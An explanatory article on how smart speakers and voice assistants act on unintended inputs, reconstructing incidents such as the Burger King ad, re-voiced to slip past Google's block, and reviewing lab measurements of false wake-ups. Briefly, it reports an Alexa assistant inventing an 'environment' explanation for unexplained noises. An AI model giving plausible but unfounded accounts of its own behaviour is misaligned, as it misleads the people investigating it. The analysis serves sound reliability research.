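# How consumer AI devices fail on unintended inputs, and what testing before release can show

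## How a device turns sound into action

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with built-in microphones, an internet connection and a voice assistant. The assistant is software that answers spoken requests or carries them out. Amazon sells the Echo with Alexa, Google is moving its speakers to Gemini for Home, and Apple sells the HomePod with Siri. Versions of these assistants also run on phones, watches, headphones, glasses and home displays. People use them to play music, set timers, switch lamps, send messages and order goods, mostly hands-free.

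The microphones in a hands-free device pick up every sound in the room, but people address very little of it to the device. Television dialogue, a conversation in the hallway or a request that the software misinterprets can trigger an action that nobody wanted. An *unintended input* is a stimulus that affects a device although the designers did not mean the device to act on it. Cameras and other sensors have the same problem, but researchers have measured it best in speech.

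### The stages of a spoken command

Suppose someone says "Alexa, turn off the light". The microphones are already running, and a small program on the device, the wake-word detector, checks their signal for the *wake word*. This is the word or phrase, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", meant to make the device start listening for a command. The detector has to be small because it runs constantly on modest hardware. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) gained full control of a first-generation Amazon Echo and found that the model for one of its wake words, "Computer", took up less than 2 megabytes and that detection used about half the time of a 1 GHz processor.

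That detector scored each sound from 0 to 1 by how certain the match was. In normal use, a score above 0.57 counted as the wake word. The software logged a score from 0.1 up to 0.57 as a "near miss", without turning on the light or sending audio to Amazon. While the Echo was playing music or in a call, the threshold dropped to 0.43, presumably because the device's own sound makes a user harder to pick out. A sound that scored 0.5 would therefore wake the device during a song but not in a quiet room. These values come from October 2019 firmware on a speaker that Amazon introduced in 2014, so they don't show what thresholds an Echo on sale today uses.

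Once the detector had accepted a sound, the light ring came on and the Echo began streaming audio to Amazon, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. A larger speech recogniser in the cloud then checked for the wake word again. If it found none, it signalled the Echo to stop streaming, and the light went out within one or two seconds of the first detection. Amazon added this second check in 2017, and by 2020 Apple, Google and Microsoft had one too. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, Alexa still works this way. However, a Xiaomi speaker that Schönherr and colleagues examined seemed to upload near misses as well, without switching on its light.

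If the cloud confirmed the wake word, three stages remained. Transcription turned the rest of the audio stream into text. Interpretation identified the request in the text, which in the kitchen example means an action (switch off) and an object (this light, in this room). The system then acted on the request. For a question, Amazon's servers sent the Echo a sound file of the spoken answer and a command to stop sending microphone audio. For a lamp, the result is a switching instruction.

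An early mistake affects every later stage. If the detector accepts the wrong sound, it passes on speech that contains no command, and the later stages look for one anyway. The interpretation stage also treats a wrong word in the transcript as if someone had said it.

### Words for what goes wrong

A *false wake-up* is an activation when nobody present has addressed the device. Amazon's examples of what it calls a "false wake" include someone saying the name "Alex" and someone saying "Alexa" on the radio or television. Researchers often use a narrower definition. In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) counted an activation as a failure only if the wake word was absent from the dialogue, and Schönherr and colleagues likewise left out sounds related to the wake word. Neither study would count an activation caused by a newsreader saying "Alexa", although it is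 just as unwelcome to the household. Because definitions differ, anyone comparing published figures has to check what each study counted.

The opposite error is a *missed wake-up*, a failure to activate when a user does address the device, as when someone says "Alexa" with the extractor fan running and nothing happens. The rates of both errors depend on the *operating threshold*, the score above which a detector accepts an input. Lowering it makes the detector accept more faint or mumbled requests, but also more sounds from the television. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* lists a version of this control, a "Hey Google" sensitivity setting, among the speech options. A family whose speaker keeps interrupting films can turn the sensitivity down, but may then have to repeat requests when the dishwasher is running. As long as some television sounds score higher than some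 genuine requests, no threshold can eliminate both errors.

*Misrecognition* happens after activation, when the device transcribes a request incorrectly or misinterprets what the speaker wanted. In Amazon's example, a customer asks for the weather in Austin and gets the weather in Boston. A device can also misinterpret a request it transcribed correctly, such as by turning off the wrong light in a home with a "hall light" and a "hall night light".

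A device's *failure rate* is the number of times it fails per unit of exposure. A speaker that wakes wrongly three times during six hours of television has a rate of 0.5 per hour of television. The unit matters because an hour of one show can contain more than twice as much speech as an hour of another. Dubois and colleagues played twelve TV series to smart speakers, and the dialogue ranged from 76 words a minute (*Narcos*) to 177 (*Gilmore Girls*). They reported their results both per hour and per 10,000 words.

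The last term, *operational profile*, means the conditions and inputs a device is exposed to in use and how often each occurs. If one household has the television on for an hour a day and another for six, then at 0.5 false wake-ups per hour of television, the first can expect about 3.5 a week and the second 21, even with identical speakers and settings. Kitchen noise, such as fans, running water and children talking over each other, may change the rate itself. Predicting how often a buyer's device will fail therefore requires an operational profile as well as a failure rate from a laboratory.

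### Three sources of unintended input

Broadcast sound comes from televisions, radios, podcasts and videos on phones. It brings many different voices into the room, often for hours a day, and a tester can replay it exactly. It also reaches many homes at once. Schönherr and colleagues describe how Amazon registers a large peak of simultaneous activations when someone says the wake word on live television. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when one event makes many devices fail together.

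Talk between people is harder to study, since it is private and no two households produce the same conversation. It also resembles a command more closely than most television does. "Turn that off, would you?" may be addressed to a smart speaker or to another person. Speech addressed to the device, rather than to another person or from a broadcast, is called *device-directed speech*. The words alone are often not enough to identify it. A human listener would also consider where the person was facing, the tone of voice and what came before, and software needs some substitute for those cues.

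A device can also mishear speech that the user did direct at it. A filter against television and side conversations ought to let this speech through, but the device gets the words wrong and acts on a request that nobody made. Engadget's *Why your smart speaker keeps misunderstanding you (and how to fix it)* lists background noise, echoes, distance from the microphone and smart-home devices with similar names as the usual causes in the home. Because the user expects something to happen at that moment, a wrong action may pass for the right one until somebody checks.

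People who mean harm can use the same openings deliberately, and security researchers study such attacks as a subject of their own.

### Voice assistants in late 2026

Users once had to say the wake word before nearly every request. One exception was Alexa's optional Follow-Up Mode, which let a user make a second request shortly after the first reply without saying "Alexa" again (MacRumors, 2018). Users still had to make requests one at a time, and could not ask Alexa to adjust the lights and the thermostat in a single sentence.

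This exception is now the default with Alexa+, the new version of Alexa, which Amazon now offers to everyone in the United States. When a customer joins Alexa+, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode for compatible Echo devices and leaves it on even if the customer later returns to the earlier version. Amazon tells users to say "Alexa" once and keep talking for as long as the blue light is on. On some Echo Show displays, a person who is in view of the camera and facing the screen can also interrupt Alexa without the wake word.

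Google brought a similar feature, Continued Conversation, to Gemini for Home in April 2026 (Android Authority, 2026). It keeps the microphone active for a few seconds after a reply. The owner has to turn the feature on, but it then works for everyone in the house, including guests, according to Google's *Make chats more natural and efficient with Continued Conversation*. Siri could already take follow-up questions without a wake word before this year's new version, according to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Siri Update Will Let Users Make Multiple Requests at Once* (2026).

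During the follow-up window, the seconds after a reply, the device can respond to speech without a wake word. A wake word is a fairly unusual sound that most household talk does not contain. Without it, the software has to judge from ordinary speech whether the person is still talking to the device. Amazon admits that the software sometimes gets this wrong, for example when a user asks Alexa a question and then turns to speak to someone else in the room. The window also makes false wake-ups more serious. If a line of television dialogue wakes a speaker and it answers, the answer can open a new window, and the next line of dialogue arrives while it is open.

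Wearable devices can use other signals in place of the wake word. Apple (2026) announced that users of the Vision Pro headset can start Siri by looking at its floating image and beginning to speak. A wearer who glances at the image while talking to another person could plausibly start Siri by accident. Amazon also lists "Smart Glasses with Alexa" among the accessories that can read out a phone's notifications. People wear headsets and glasses on the street, on trains and in offices, so the operational profile of these devices includes strangers' conversations and station announcements that a kitchen speaker would not normally pick up.

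Some modes keep listening for much longer than a few seconds. Subscribers to Google's paid home plan can say "Hey Google, let's chat" to open a Gemini Live session, in which they can ask follow-up questions and interrupt for as long as the session lasts. The device can therefore pick up unintended speech for minutes without another wake word. Google says users cannot give commands during these chats, such as turning on the lights or creating a calendar event, so an overheard remark can derail the conversation but should not trigger such a command. Owners of supported Amazon Echo devices can also set snoring or coughing as a standing trigger for automated actions, and a cough in a film may well sound like a real one.

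The interpretation stage has also changed. Alexa+ combines language models from Amazon's Nova family and from the AI company Anthropic, according to the trade publication PPC Land. According to MacRumors' *Siri AI in iOS 27*, a component of Apple's Siri AI called the app toolbox identifies which app functions might serve a request. If a request doesn't name an Alexa add-on, Amazon may send it to several and launch the one it considers the best fit.

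This flexibility helps people who phrase things loosely, but it probably also removes an accidental filter. An assistant with a fixed list of request patterns would often fail to match a scrap of television dialogue and reply with an apology. A language model can interpret a far wider range of sentences as plausible requests, including some that were never requests.

A single mistake can also affect more than it could in 2020. Alexa+ customers control several smart-home devices with one sentence, so one wrong room name can affect all of them. Siri AI draws on messages, emails and photos and takes actions across apps. FutureFive's *Apple launches HomeView smart home screen with Siri AI* (2026) reports that Apple's HomeView, a home display with Siri AI that goes on sale on 13 November 2026, can lock doors and close blinds by voice. However, the display shows personal content only to a recognised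 user whose phone or tablet is nearby and recently unlocked.

Not every household has these newer assistants. Apple released Siri AI on 14 September 2026 as an English-language beta that users must opt into. It is not yet available on iPhones in the European Union, according to Mint's *Apple rolls out iOS 27 with redesigned Siri AI*. Apple still offers the older version as Siri Classic, according to its *iPhone User Guide*. Google was still extending early access to Gemini for Home in August 2026. Two speakers of the same model can therefore run quite different software, and testing one may reveal little about the other.

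A misheard word can now cause an unwanted purchase long after it was spoken. Alexa allows purchases by voice unless the owner turns them off, and a spoken confirmation code is optional. With Alexa+, a customer can also set a target price, and the software places the order when the price falls below it. In Amazon's own example, this happens at 3 a.m. while the customer sleeps. If someone says "nineteen dollars" and the transcript reads "ninety", the mistake may have no visible effect until the order goes out weeks later, with nobody in the room to notice.

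## Reconstructing what happened in known incidents

Most of what the public knows about these failures comes from news stories. A typical story describes what the device did and how its owner felt about it. It often leaves out what an engineer would need in order to prevent a repeat, such as the exact words that set the device off and the reason nothing stopped the action. Filling in the same record for every incident makes such gaps visible. The record has six entries:

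- the stimulus, in its original wording if possible
- the stage that failed (detection, transcription, interpretation or action)
- the safeguard that was missing or did not work
- the number of devices exposed to the stimulus, which is not the same as the number that reacted
- the harm
- the evidence for each of these facts, including who saw it first-hand, who only repeated it and who had an interest in the answer

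"Unknown" is a proper entry, and the fourth line will usually need it. For five well-known incidents, the record looks like this:

| Incident | Stimulus | What went wrong | Safeguard | Devices exposed | Harm | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, 2017 | A newsreader's remark about Alexa and a dollhouse | Echos reportedly took a broadcast remark for an order | Spoken "yes" before purchase; seems to have worked | Unknown | Nuisance; no confirmed purchase | Viewers' complaints to the station |
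| Burger King, 2017 | "OK Google" and a question in an advertisement | No check on who was speaking | Block on the advertisement; a new recording got past it | Unknown | Nuisance; strangers could edit the answer | Reporters' observations, advertiser's statements |
| Portland, 2018 | Conversation at home | Four mishearings in a row | Two spoken questions; background talk "answered" both | One household's | Private talk reached an employee | The recording; Amazon's account of the cause |
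| Laughter, 2018 | Sounds resembling "Alexa, laugh", according to Amazon | False wake-up and misrecognition | None before the fix | Unknown | Fright | Users' posts; Amazon's explanation |
| Meta Connect, 2025 | A command over loudspeakers | Glasses obeyed another person's voice; a server overloaded | No check of the wearer's voice | Unknown | Failed demonstration | One executive's account |

### The San Diego dollhouse broadcast

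A six-year-old girl in Dallas reportedly asked her family's Echo Dot, "Can you play dollhouse with me and get me a dollhouse?" Four pounds of sugar cookies and a dollhouse costing about $160 then arrived. When the San Diego station XETV covered the story on its morning show in early January 2017, the anchor Jim Patton said, "I love the little girl, saying 'Alexa ordered me a dollhouse.'" Viewers complained that their Echo devices "had tried to order doll houses", according to the station's own account, which Adweek relayed.

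Other press accounts reported the attempts as purchases. Next TV's *San Diego Anchor Sends Alexa Devices on Spending Spree* described a "buying spree". An article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, mentions "numerous orders". Hackett (2017) wrote in *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy* that the devices had placed orders, but wrote in the next paragraph that "a handful" of people had reported attempts and that Patton did not think any had gone through. Patton's knowledge was limited. GOOD quotes him saying he had seen one other email and heard of further emails and calls to the news desk.

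The fact-checking site Snopes looked for viewers who had received an unwanted dollhouse and found none. It also tried the girl's sentence on two Alexa devices, and one reply was "now shuffling songs by Bauhaus". Only the word "order" seemed to start a purchase, and Alexa then always gave a price and waited for a spoken "yes". An unnamed source told Adweek that dollhouse orders had not surged after the broadcast. Amazon also dismissed the original Dallas story, arguing that two accidental orders would have needed two accidental confirmations. Reports that the family was charged for the goods and gave the dollhouse away contradict this, so the Dallas purchase remains in dispute.

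In the San Diego incident, viewers' complaints are evidence that devices tried to place orders, but there is no good evidence that any order was completed. The confirmation step makes a completed order less likely but can't rule it out, because the television or somebody in the room could say "yes". In its statement, Amazon explained how voice purchasing works but didn't give a count of orders, which would have been much stronger evidence.

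Patton used the real wake word, so the detector worked correctly. But he said "ordered", which is not a command, so any Echo that tried to buy a dollhouse must have misheard the ending or treated the sentence as a command despite its grammar. The headline of The Register's *TV anchor says live on-air 'Alexa, order me a dollhouse'* (2017) obscures this second mistake by changing "ordered" to "order", although the article quotes Patton correctly. The article also points out that voice purchasing was already on by default in 2017, and the Echo did not distinguish between speakers.

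### Burger King's advertisement and Google's block

Three months later, Burger King deliberately set off smart speakers through a television broadcast, as XETV had done by accident. On 12 April 2017 it released a 15-second television advertisement in which an actor in the company's uniform says, "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Google Home speakers within earshot responded by reading out the start of Wikipedia's article on the Whopper. Members of the public soon rewrote that article, and for a while anyone could influence what the speakers read out by editing it. One edit called the Whopper the "worst hamburger product" and another added cyanide to its ingredients, according to the BBC's *Burger King advert sabotaged on Wikipedia*.

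The speech system worked at every stage, detecting the right phrase, transcribing the question and finding an answer. But the speaker could not tell a television from a member of the household, whether or not the advertiser meant to trigger it. Google's own Super Bowl advertisement had accidentally set off Google Home speakers in February, according to viewers on Twitter and Reisinger's *Google Home's Super Bowl Ad Caused an Unexpected Activity* (2017). Other makers' products had the same weakness. In 2014 an Xbox commercial reportedly turned on consoles across the United States, and in 2018 an advertisement for televised basketball contained "Hey Siri" and woke HomePods, according to Chang's *An 'NBA on TNT' ad is triggering people's HomePods*.

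The Burger King case is unusual because outsiders could watch a safeguard take effect and fail within a day. About three hours after the advertisement's release, Google Home still lit up when it heard the advertisement but did not answer, according to Las Vegas Review-Journal's *New Burger King ad triggers viewers Google Home devices* (2017). It still answered people who asked for the definition themselves. The block therefore acted after the wake-word detector, which fits a report in E-Commerce Times that Google had made the change on its servers. Google did not publicly confirm any block and said only that it had "no involvement" in the campaign.

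That same night, Burger King aired altered versions during two late-night talk shows. A spokeswoman claimed that these "100% triggered" the speakers, and the company told the BBC that it had re-voiced the advertisement with a "different intonation". The percentage is an advertiser's untested claim, but if the new versions worked at all, Google had probably blocked only audio close to one particular recording, as an acoustic fingerprint does. Google would have to add another block of that kind after each new advertisement. Such blocks also leave advertisers with little reason to stop, and D&AD's *Google Home of The Whopper* lists nine awards for the campaign.

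### The conversation sent from Portland

In May 2018 a woman in the Portland area, whom the Seattle television station KIRO 7 identified only as Danielle, got a call from one of her husband's employees in Seattle. He told her to unplug her Alexa devices, because he had received recordings from inside her house. The couple doubted him until he mentioned that they had been talking about hardwood floors. Amazon later explained how an Echo had come to send the recording:

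1. A word in the background conversation sounded like "Alexa", and the Echo woke.
2. The software took the talk that followed for a request to send a message. Alexa asked, "To whom?"
3. The software matched more of the conversation to a name in the contact list. Alexa said the name and asked whether it was right.
4. The software took something in the conversation for "right", and the message went out.

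The first error is a false wake-up even under researchers' narrower definition, and the other three are misrecognitions. The sound presumably also passed Amazon's second check, which runs in the cloud.

Amazon called the chain of events unlikely, but the four mistakes were not independent. The couple kept talking, so the device had new speech to misinterpret after each question. Software that has just asked for a name or a "yes" is also probably more likely to interpret whatever it picks up next as one. Both questions relied on the same microphones and speech recogniser, in the same noisy conversation, so they were not two separate safeguards. Multiplying the probabilities of the individual mistakes would therefore underestimate the chance of all four happening together. If each had one chance in a hundred, for example, that calculation would give one in a hundred million.

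Danielle told KIRO 7 that the device gave no audible warning before sending a recording, whereas Amazon said that Alexa asked two questions aloud. Both could be true, because she had devices in every room and one may have spoken where nobody was listening, or too quietly to be heard over the conversation. If so, the remedy is a warning that people notice. If the Echo never played the questions, the software had a different fault and Amazon's explanation is wrong. Amazon's logs might show which happened. Danielle says an engineer told her that the logs confirmed what had happened to her, but she also says he gave no specifics about the cause.

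The leak is well attested, since the employee described the conversation and Danielle later listened to the recording. The explanation comes only from Amazon. If it is correct, no component broke. Two US senators wrote to Amazon, saying they feared the device had "performed precisely how it was designed", according to GigaLaw's *Senators Question Amazon About Echo-Recording Incident*. They also asked how many similar complaints Amazon had received, according to Gizmodo's *Senators Ask Jeff Bezos Just How Many Complaints Amazon's Received About Eavesdropping*. Amazon had told KIRO 7 that the event was "extremely rare" but gave no number.

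### Alexa's laughter

A few months before the Portland story, Echo owners reported that Alexa had laughed for no apparent reason. One was about to fall asleep, and another was discussing something confidential at the office. *Alexa laughs*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, collects several of these complaints from late February and early March 2018. On 7 March Amazon said that in rare circumstances Alexa could mistakenly hear the phrase "Alexa, laugh".

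The company changed both the command and the response. It replaced the short phrase with "Alexa, can you laugh?", which should make the error rarer because a stray noise or scrap of talk is less likely to match a longer phrase by chance. The drawback is that Alexa ignores anyone who still uses the old command. The company also made Alexa say "Sure, I can laugh" before laughing. This doesn't prevent the error, but it lets people in the room know that the device interpreted something as a request, which makes an unexpected laugh much less alarming.

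Amazon said it had deployed the fix by the end of the day (Gurman, 2018, *Amazon Says It Has Fixed Randomly Laughing Alexa Speakers*). On 8 March a commenter on the Language Log post tried the new phrase and got the new preface, followed by "Tee Hee" instead of the old belly laugh, so the new response had reached at least one customer. It is unclear whether the fix solved the problem, because Amazon didn't say how often Alexa had laughed by mistake before or after it.

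Some complaints don't fit Amazon's explanation well. The owner in the office noticed no chime to suggest that the device had woken, but this is weak evidence because the Echo's light ring also signals an activation and he may not have been looking. A user quoted by Fortune (2018) reported that an Echo Dot had laughed several times, but not with Alexa's normal laugh, which is harder to explain. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon confirms Alexa is randomly laughing at Echo users* (2018) also noted that Amazon had not explained the reports of laughter without a voice prompt. The misheard command probably caused many of the laughs, but the record should list the stimulus for the rest as unknown.

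### Meta's smart glasses on stage

At Meta's Connect conference in September 2025, the chef Jack Mancuso demonstrated Live AI, a mode in which Meta's smart glasses continuously stream what the wearer sees to an assistant. The wearer can talk to the assistant without repeating the wake word. Mancuso started a session by saying "Hey Meta, start Live AI." When he asked what to do first for a steak sauce, the assistant repeatedly told him that he had already combined the base ingredients. He gave up, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, blamed the Wi-Fi.

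Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later gave a different cause, reported in TechRadar's *'We DDoS'd ourselves'*. He said Mancuso's command played over the venue's loudspeakers and started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. Meta had also routed Live AI traffic to a development server to isolate the demonstration, but the routing covered everyone on the building's wireless access points, so all those sessions reached the server at once and overloaded it. Bosworth compared this to a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a server with traffic.

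Either fault alone might not have spoiled the demonstration. If the glasses had checked for the wearer's voice, Mancuso's command would have started only his own pair. UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why Its Connect Live Demos Failed On-Stage* reports that Alexa, Google's assistant and Siri could already restrict sensitive commands to a recognised voice, but Meta AI could not. Even without that check, ordinary routing might have kept the extra sessions from being noticed on stage. Meta had rehearsed successfully with the right command and equipment, but with far fewer glasses in the building, so the rehearsal did not test what would happen in a room full of other people's devices.

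TechRadar and UploadVR both rely on Bosworth, so the two articles are not independent evidence, and he has a stake in the explanation. His account is specific and plausible, but UploadVR points out that an overload doesn't explain the repeated answer about the ingredients. The site suggests that the failing server may have replayed responses from a rehearsal, or that Meta had partly faked the demonstration. There is also no count of the glasses. Bosworth's rough figure of 2,500 or 3,000 radios in the room covers wireless devices of all kinds.

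A video call also failed on stage that day. Bosworth attributed the failure to a timing bug, in which the display went to sleep just as the call arrived. The cause was an ordinary software fault rather than an unintended input.

### Single-user reports from 2026

Some of this year's Alexa stories each rely on one household's account. In June a Reddit user posted a video in which Alexa makes "guttural sounds" while counting from 1 to 40 with the family's children. The user had access to Alexa+ and claimed to have reproduced the sounds at least ten times. No one on Android Authority's staff could reproduce them on their own devices, according to the site's article *Alexa is scaring the heck out of one family, and nobody knows*, though one commenter described a similar problem. The family had asked Alexa to count, so the cause may be a fault in the speech output rather than unintended input.

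A report from March is more serious and even harder to analyse. OECD's *Amazon Alexa Makes Inappropriate Comments to Child, Prompting Parental Outrage* (2026) describes sexually inappropriate comments by Alexa to a four-year-old girl in Texas, whose mother then removed every Alexa device from the home. Software wrote this summary for the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, and it includes neither the girl's words nor the version of Alexa involved. An engineer could record the harm but not the stimulus or the stage at which Alexa failed, and so could not tell whether Alexa misheard a harmless sentence or heard it correctly and gave a bad answer.

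Assistants built on language models add a new kind of doubtful evidence, which is their own explanation of an incident. When the family asked about the noises, Alexa attributed them to something in the "environment". A language model can produce a plausible reason whether or not it has any record of the event, so an investigator should treat the reply as part of the incident and look for the cause in the logs.

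### What incident collections cannot show

Anyone who wants more than five cases will probably turn to a public database, starting with the AI Incident Database's *Incident 34*, "Amazon Alexa Responding to Environmental Inputs". The entry groups 35 news reports, about half of which retell the dollhouse story. The others range from an Echo that lit up for a couple in the year Amazon put it on general sale to a British viewer's Echo that tried to order cat food during a commercial. The entry gives a single date for all these events, January 2018, which is a year after the San Diego broadcast.

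The entry's description also merges separate events into one, in which a Super Bowl advertisement made Alexa devices play whale sounds, switch hall lights and order cat food. The news reports in the same entry link the whale sounds to Google's advertisement and Google Home, and the cat food to an Amazon commercial in Britain. TechRadar's *Super Bowl ad triggers viewers' Google Home devices* (2017) reported that Echo devices had stayed quiet during the game. A researcher who relied on the description alone would blame the wrong company's product for the whale sounds.

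Counts of database entries and news articles are both unreliable measures of how many incidents occurred. The AI Incident Database lists the dollhouse broadcast under the same number as several other events, but gives the Portland recording its own entry. The number of articles mainly reflects how often newsrooms copied one another.

Nobody can work out a failure rate from a collection of failures, even a perfectly edited one, because it doesn't record the devices that were exposed to the same input and didn't react. Suppose twenty viewers complain that a broadcast set off their speakers. The complaints would look the same whether 200 speakers were within earshot and one in ten reacted, or 20,000 were and one in a thousand did.

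Reported cases are also a skewed sample, because strange incidents such as laughter at midnight or an unexpected dollhouse order make better stories. OECD's *Eerie Unsolicited Alexa Interactions Spark Privacy Fears* (2024) draws on TikTok and Reddit posts about whispered dog commands and mysterious goodbyes. It may well be more common for a speaker to wake during a film, send a few seconds of sound to a server and return to standby, but that gives its owner nothing to post about. Publicity also prompts further reports. During the laughter episode, one Echo owner replied to other users' posts to say that Alexa had started listing local cemeteries and funeral homes the night before. That incident might never have become public without the laughter stories.

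For the same reason, a fall in reports is hard to interpret. A speaker that responded to the television was a novelty in 2017. Most people have since heard of this happening, so editors have less reason to print the story again, however often it still happens.

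## Measuring how often a device wakes by mistake

A laboratory can measure how often a smart speaker wakes by mistake by playing it hours of recordings and counting the false wake-ups. Incident reports can't supply this rate. Two academic teams ran such tests in 2019 and 2020. Both tested Apple's HomePod, but the rates calculated from their counts differ by a factor of 13.

### The steps of a test

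The tester first needs audio that resembles conversation and sounds the same on every run. Dubois and colleagues used 217 episodes of twelve Netflix series, which contained 134 hours of audio and just over a million words. The closed captions let them look up what an actor was saying when a device woke. The researchers decided against having people read from scripts, which would have been expensive and offered few voices, and against audiobooks, which usually have a single narrator.

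The researchers put the smart speakers in an insulated cabinet and played the episodes through ordinary loudspeakers at about the volume of a casual conversation. They had reset every device to factory settings, in case it had adapted to voices it had heard. They also turned the devices' own volume down to limit the effect of any spoken replies.

An outsider can't see inside the device to tell whether it has woken, so the team relied on three outward signs:

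- A camera filmed the indicator lights. Software compared each frame with a picture of the devices at rest, and the researchers checked every hit by eye.
- Amazon and Google let customers see a log of recorded activations. Apple and Microsoft offered nothing the team could use.
- A router recorded the network traffic. Encryption hid the content, so the team could only look for bursts of outgoing data.

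To decide how large a burst of traffic had to be to count as a wake, the researchers recorded a week of idle traffic and then asked each speaker a short question at least 135 times. They set the limit halfway between the largest idle peak and the smallest peak during a question. For the Echo Dot, the limit was 12.2 kilobytes a second, halfway between peaks of 8.9 and 15.5. The method failed for the HomePod because its idle traffic peaked at 146 kilobytes a second, while one question produced a peak of only 7.

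The camera and the cloud logs agreed on more than 96% of activations, and the published counts rely on the camera. The logs lacked four activations that the camera caught, although three of them had left a burst of traffic. The team could not rule out that the camera had missed some activations, so it treats its counts as a lower bound.

Both studies then removed activations caused by the wake word itself. Dubois and colleagues searched the captions around each activation for the exact word, so waking to "Alexandria" counted as a failure. Schönherr and colleagues had two people review a video of each event, and also excluded activations caused by words such as "Alexander" and "computerized". The same activation could therefore count as a failure in one study but not in the other.

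Finally, the tester replays the passage around each activation, usually about ten times, and counts how often the device wakes again. The first team counted every activation it had seen and used the replays only to describe how consistent each one was, whereas the second counted an activation only if a replay reproduced it.

A speaker that has crashed or lost its connection looks like one that never wakes by mistake. To catch this, Schönherr and colleagues regularly played a test signal containing every device's wake word, and rebooted the speakers if any failed to respond properly.

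### Where the figure of 0.95 an hour comes from

Dubois and colleagues played the full 134 hours twice in Boston in November 2019 and twice in London in January 2020, for a total of 536 hours. They tested a Google Home Mini, a HomePod, two generations of Amazon's Echo Dot and the Invoke, a speaker sold only in the United States that used Microsoft's assistant Cortana. They tested each Echo Dot with four wake words in turn ("Alexa", "Amazon", "Computer" and "Echo"), which made eleven combinations of device and wake word.

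The study's best-known result is a maximum of 0.95 false wake-ups an hour, or 1.43 per 10,000 words. Every device's average was much lower. The Invoke had the most distinct events in the Boston tests, with 54, or 0.40 per hour of audio. The second-generation Echo Dot had 53 when its wake word was "Echo", and the HomePod had 51.

The paper's breakdown by series lists the maximum for that Echo Dot during about 11 hours of *Riverdale*, but the team's web page lists it for the Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*. The arithmetic supports the paper. The *Riverdale* episodes contained about 70,000 words, so a rate of 1.43 per 10,000 words means ten events. Over roughly 11 hours, that is about 0.95 an hour, allowing for rounding. *The West Wing* had 96,000 words in about the same time, so 0.95 an hour would have been only 1.1 per 10,000 words. The paper also gives the Home Mini's highest rate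 for any series as 0.60 an hour, during *The Big Bang Theory*.

The headline figure comes from about ten events and is the highest of 132 results (eleven combinations across twelve series). A buyer who multiplied it by a household's yearly television hours would badly overestimate the number of false wake-ups, even for the worst device in the test.

The average of 0.40 an hour also depends on how the team combined its two plays. It counted an event once even if it happened in both, but divided by 134 hours rather than the 268 hours it had played. The Invoke would have woken 0.20 times an hour (54 times in 268 hours) if every event had happened in only one play, and 0.40 times an hour if every event had happened in both. A household that watches each episode once should expect a rate between the two, probably nearer 0.20, because most events rarely recurred.

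The press reported an even higher number before the paper was published. *Smart speakers can mistakenly record audio nearly 20 times per day* (Abril, 2020) covered an early version of the analysis, which Dubois and colleagues now label as preliminary. At 0.40 false wake-ups an hour, it would take 50 hours of television to cause twenty.

The rate of events also varied with the type of programme. Across all eleven combinations, *The West Wing* caused the most events per hour and *Narcos* the most per word. Many of the *Narcos* events came from Spanish dialogue, and the researchers noticed other events during mumbled or heavily accented speech.

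The London tests produced fewer events than the Boston tests on nearly every device, and few events occurred in both places. The Google Home Mini had the most in common, with five. The cabinets and rooms differed, and the speakers may have had different software for British customers, so the country itself may not explain the difference.

### Counts from 312 hours of audio

Schönherr and colleagues placed eleven smart speakers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber and taped a light sensor over each speaker's indicator light. Their main test used 13 samples of English audio, each 24 hours long. Five came from television series, four from American newscasts, and three from speech-research collections of people reading aloud. The last came from CHiME, a collection of recordings of dinner parties in people's homes.

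The totals in the paper's text leave out the dinner parties, whereas its table includes them. Alexa, for instance, has 99 false wake-ups in the text and 100 in the table. A rate for all 312 hours therefore needs the counts from the table, which are as follows for the seven speakers that listened for English wake words:

| Wake word and speaker | False wake-ups in 312 hours | Rate per hour | 95% Poisson interval | Fewest and most in one 24-hour sample |
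|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortana (Invoke) | 198 | 0.63 | 0.55–0.73 | 1 and 29 |
| Alexa (Echo Dot) | 100 | 0.32 | 0.26–0.39 | 0 and 22 |
| Computer (Echo Dot) | 80 | 0.26 | 0.20–0.32 | 0 and 21 |
| Amazon (Echo Dot) | 67 | 0.21 | 0.17–0.27 | 0 and 15 |
| Echo (Echo Dot) | 43 | 0.14 | 0.10–0.19 | 0 and 14 |
| OK/Hey Google (Home Mini) | 23 | 0.07 | 0.05–0.11 | 0 and 11 |
| Hey Siri (HomePod) | 9 | 0.029 | 0.013–0.055 | 0 and 2 |

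These rates are again per hour of distinct audio, since the team played each sample twice. They also include activations that the cloud check cancelled.

The ranking could change if failures included waking when someone in the recordings really said the wake word. "Amazon" was said in 67 further cases, mostly by newsreaders talking about the company or fires in the rainforest. If the Echo Dot woke each time, its rate for "Amazon" would double to 0.43 an hour and overtake the rate for "Alexa", which would rise only to 0.34.

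The dinner parties were the only recordings of people talking to each other at home, and they produced a different ranking. In those 24 hours, Cortana woke by mistake once, Google seven times and "Amazon" ten times. The researchers attributed the generally low counts to the smaller amount of speech. A single day of recordings can't establish a new ranking, but it is a reason not to assume that the ranking from television and read-aloud text applies to conversation at home.

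The team also played about six hours of environmental noise without speech or music, and no speaker woke. At the rates in the table, six hours of speech would have woken the seven speakers about ten times in total, so noise seems to be a much weaker trigger. But a car horn in *The Simpsons* did wake Alexa, and a ringing phone in *New Girl* woke the speaker listening for "Amazon".

### How much chance affects the rates

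If the researchers had picked other episodes, Siri might have woken six or thirteen times instead of nine. A *Poisson interval* estimates how far off the measured rate could be for that reason. It assumes that events happen independently and at a constant average rate.

If the HomePod's true rate were 0.013 an hour, a 312-hour test would produce about four false wake-ups on average, and only 2.5% of such tests would produce nine or more. If the true rate were 0.055, the average would be 17, and only 2.5% of tests would produce nine or fewer. The 95% interval is the range between these two rates. Its upper end is about four times its lower end because the test recorded only nine events. For Alexa, with a hundred events, the upper end is only one and a half times the lower.

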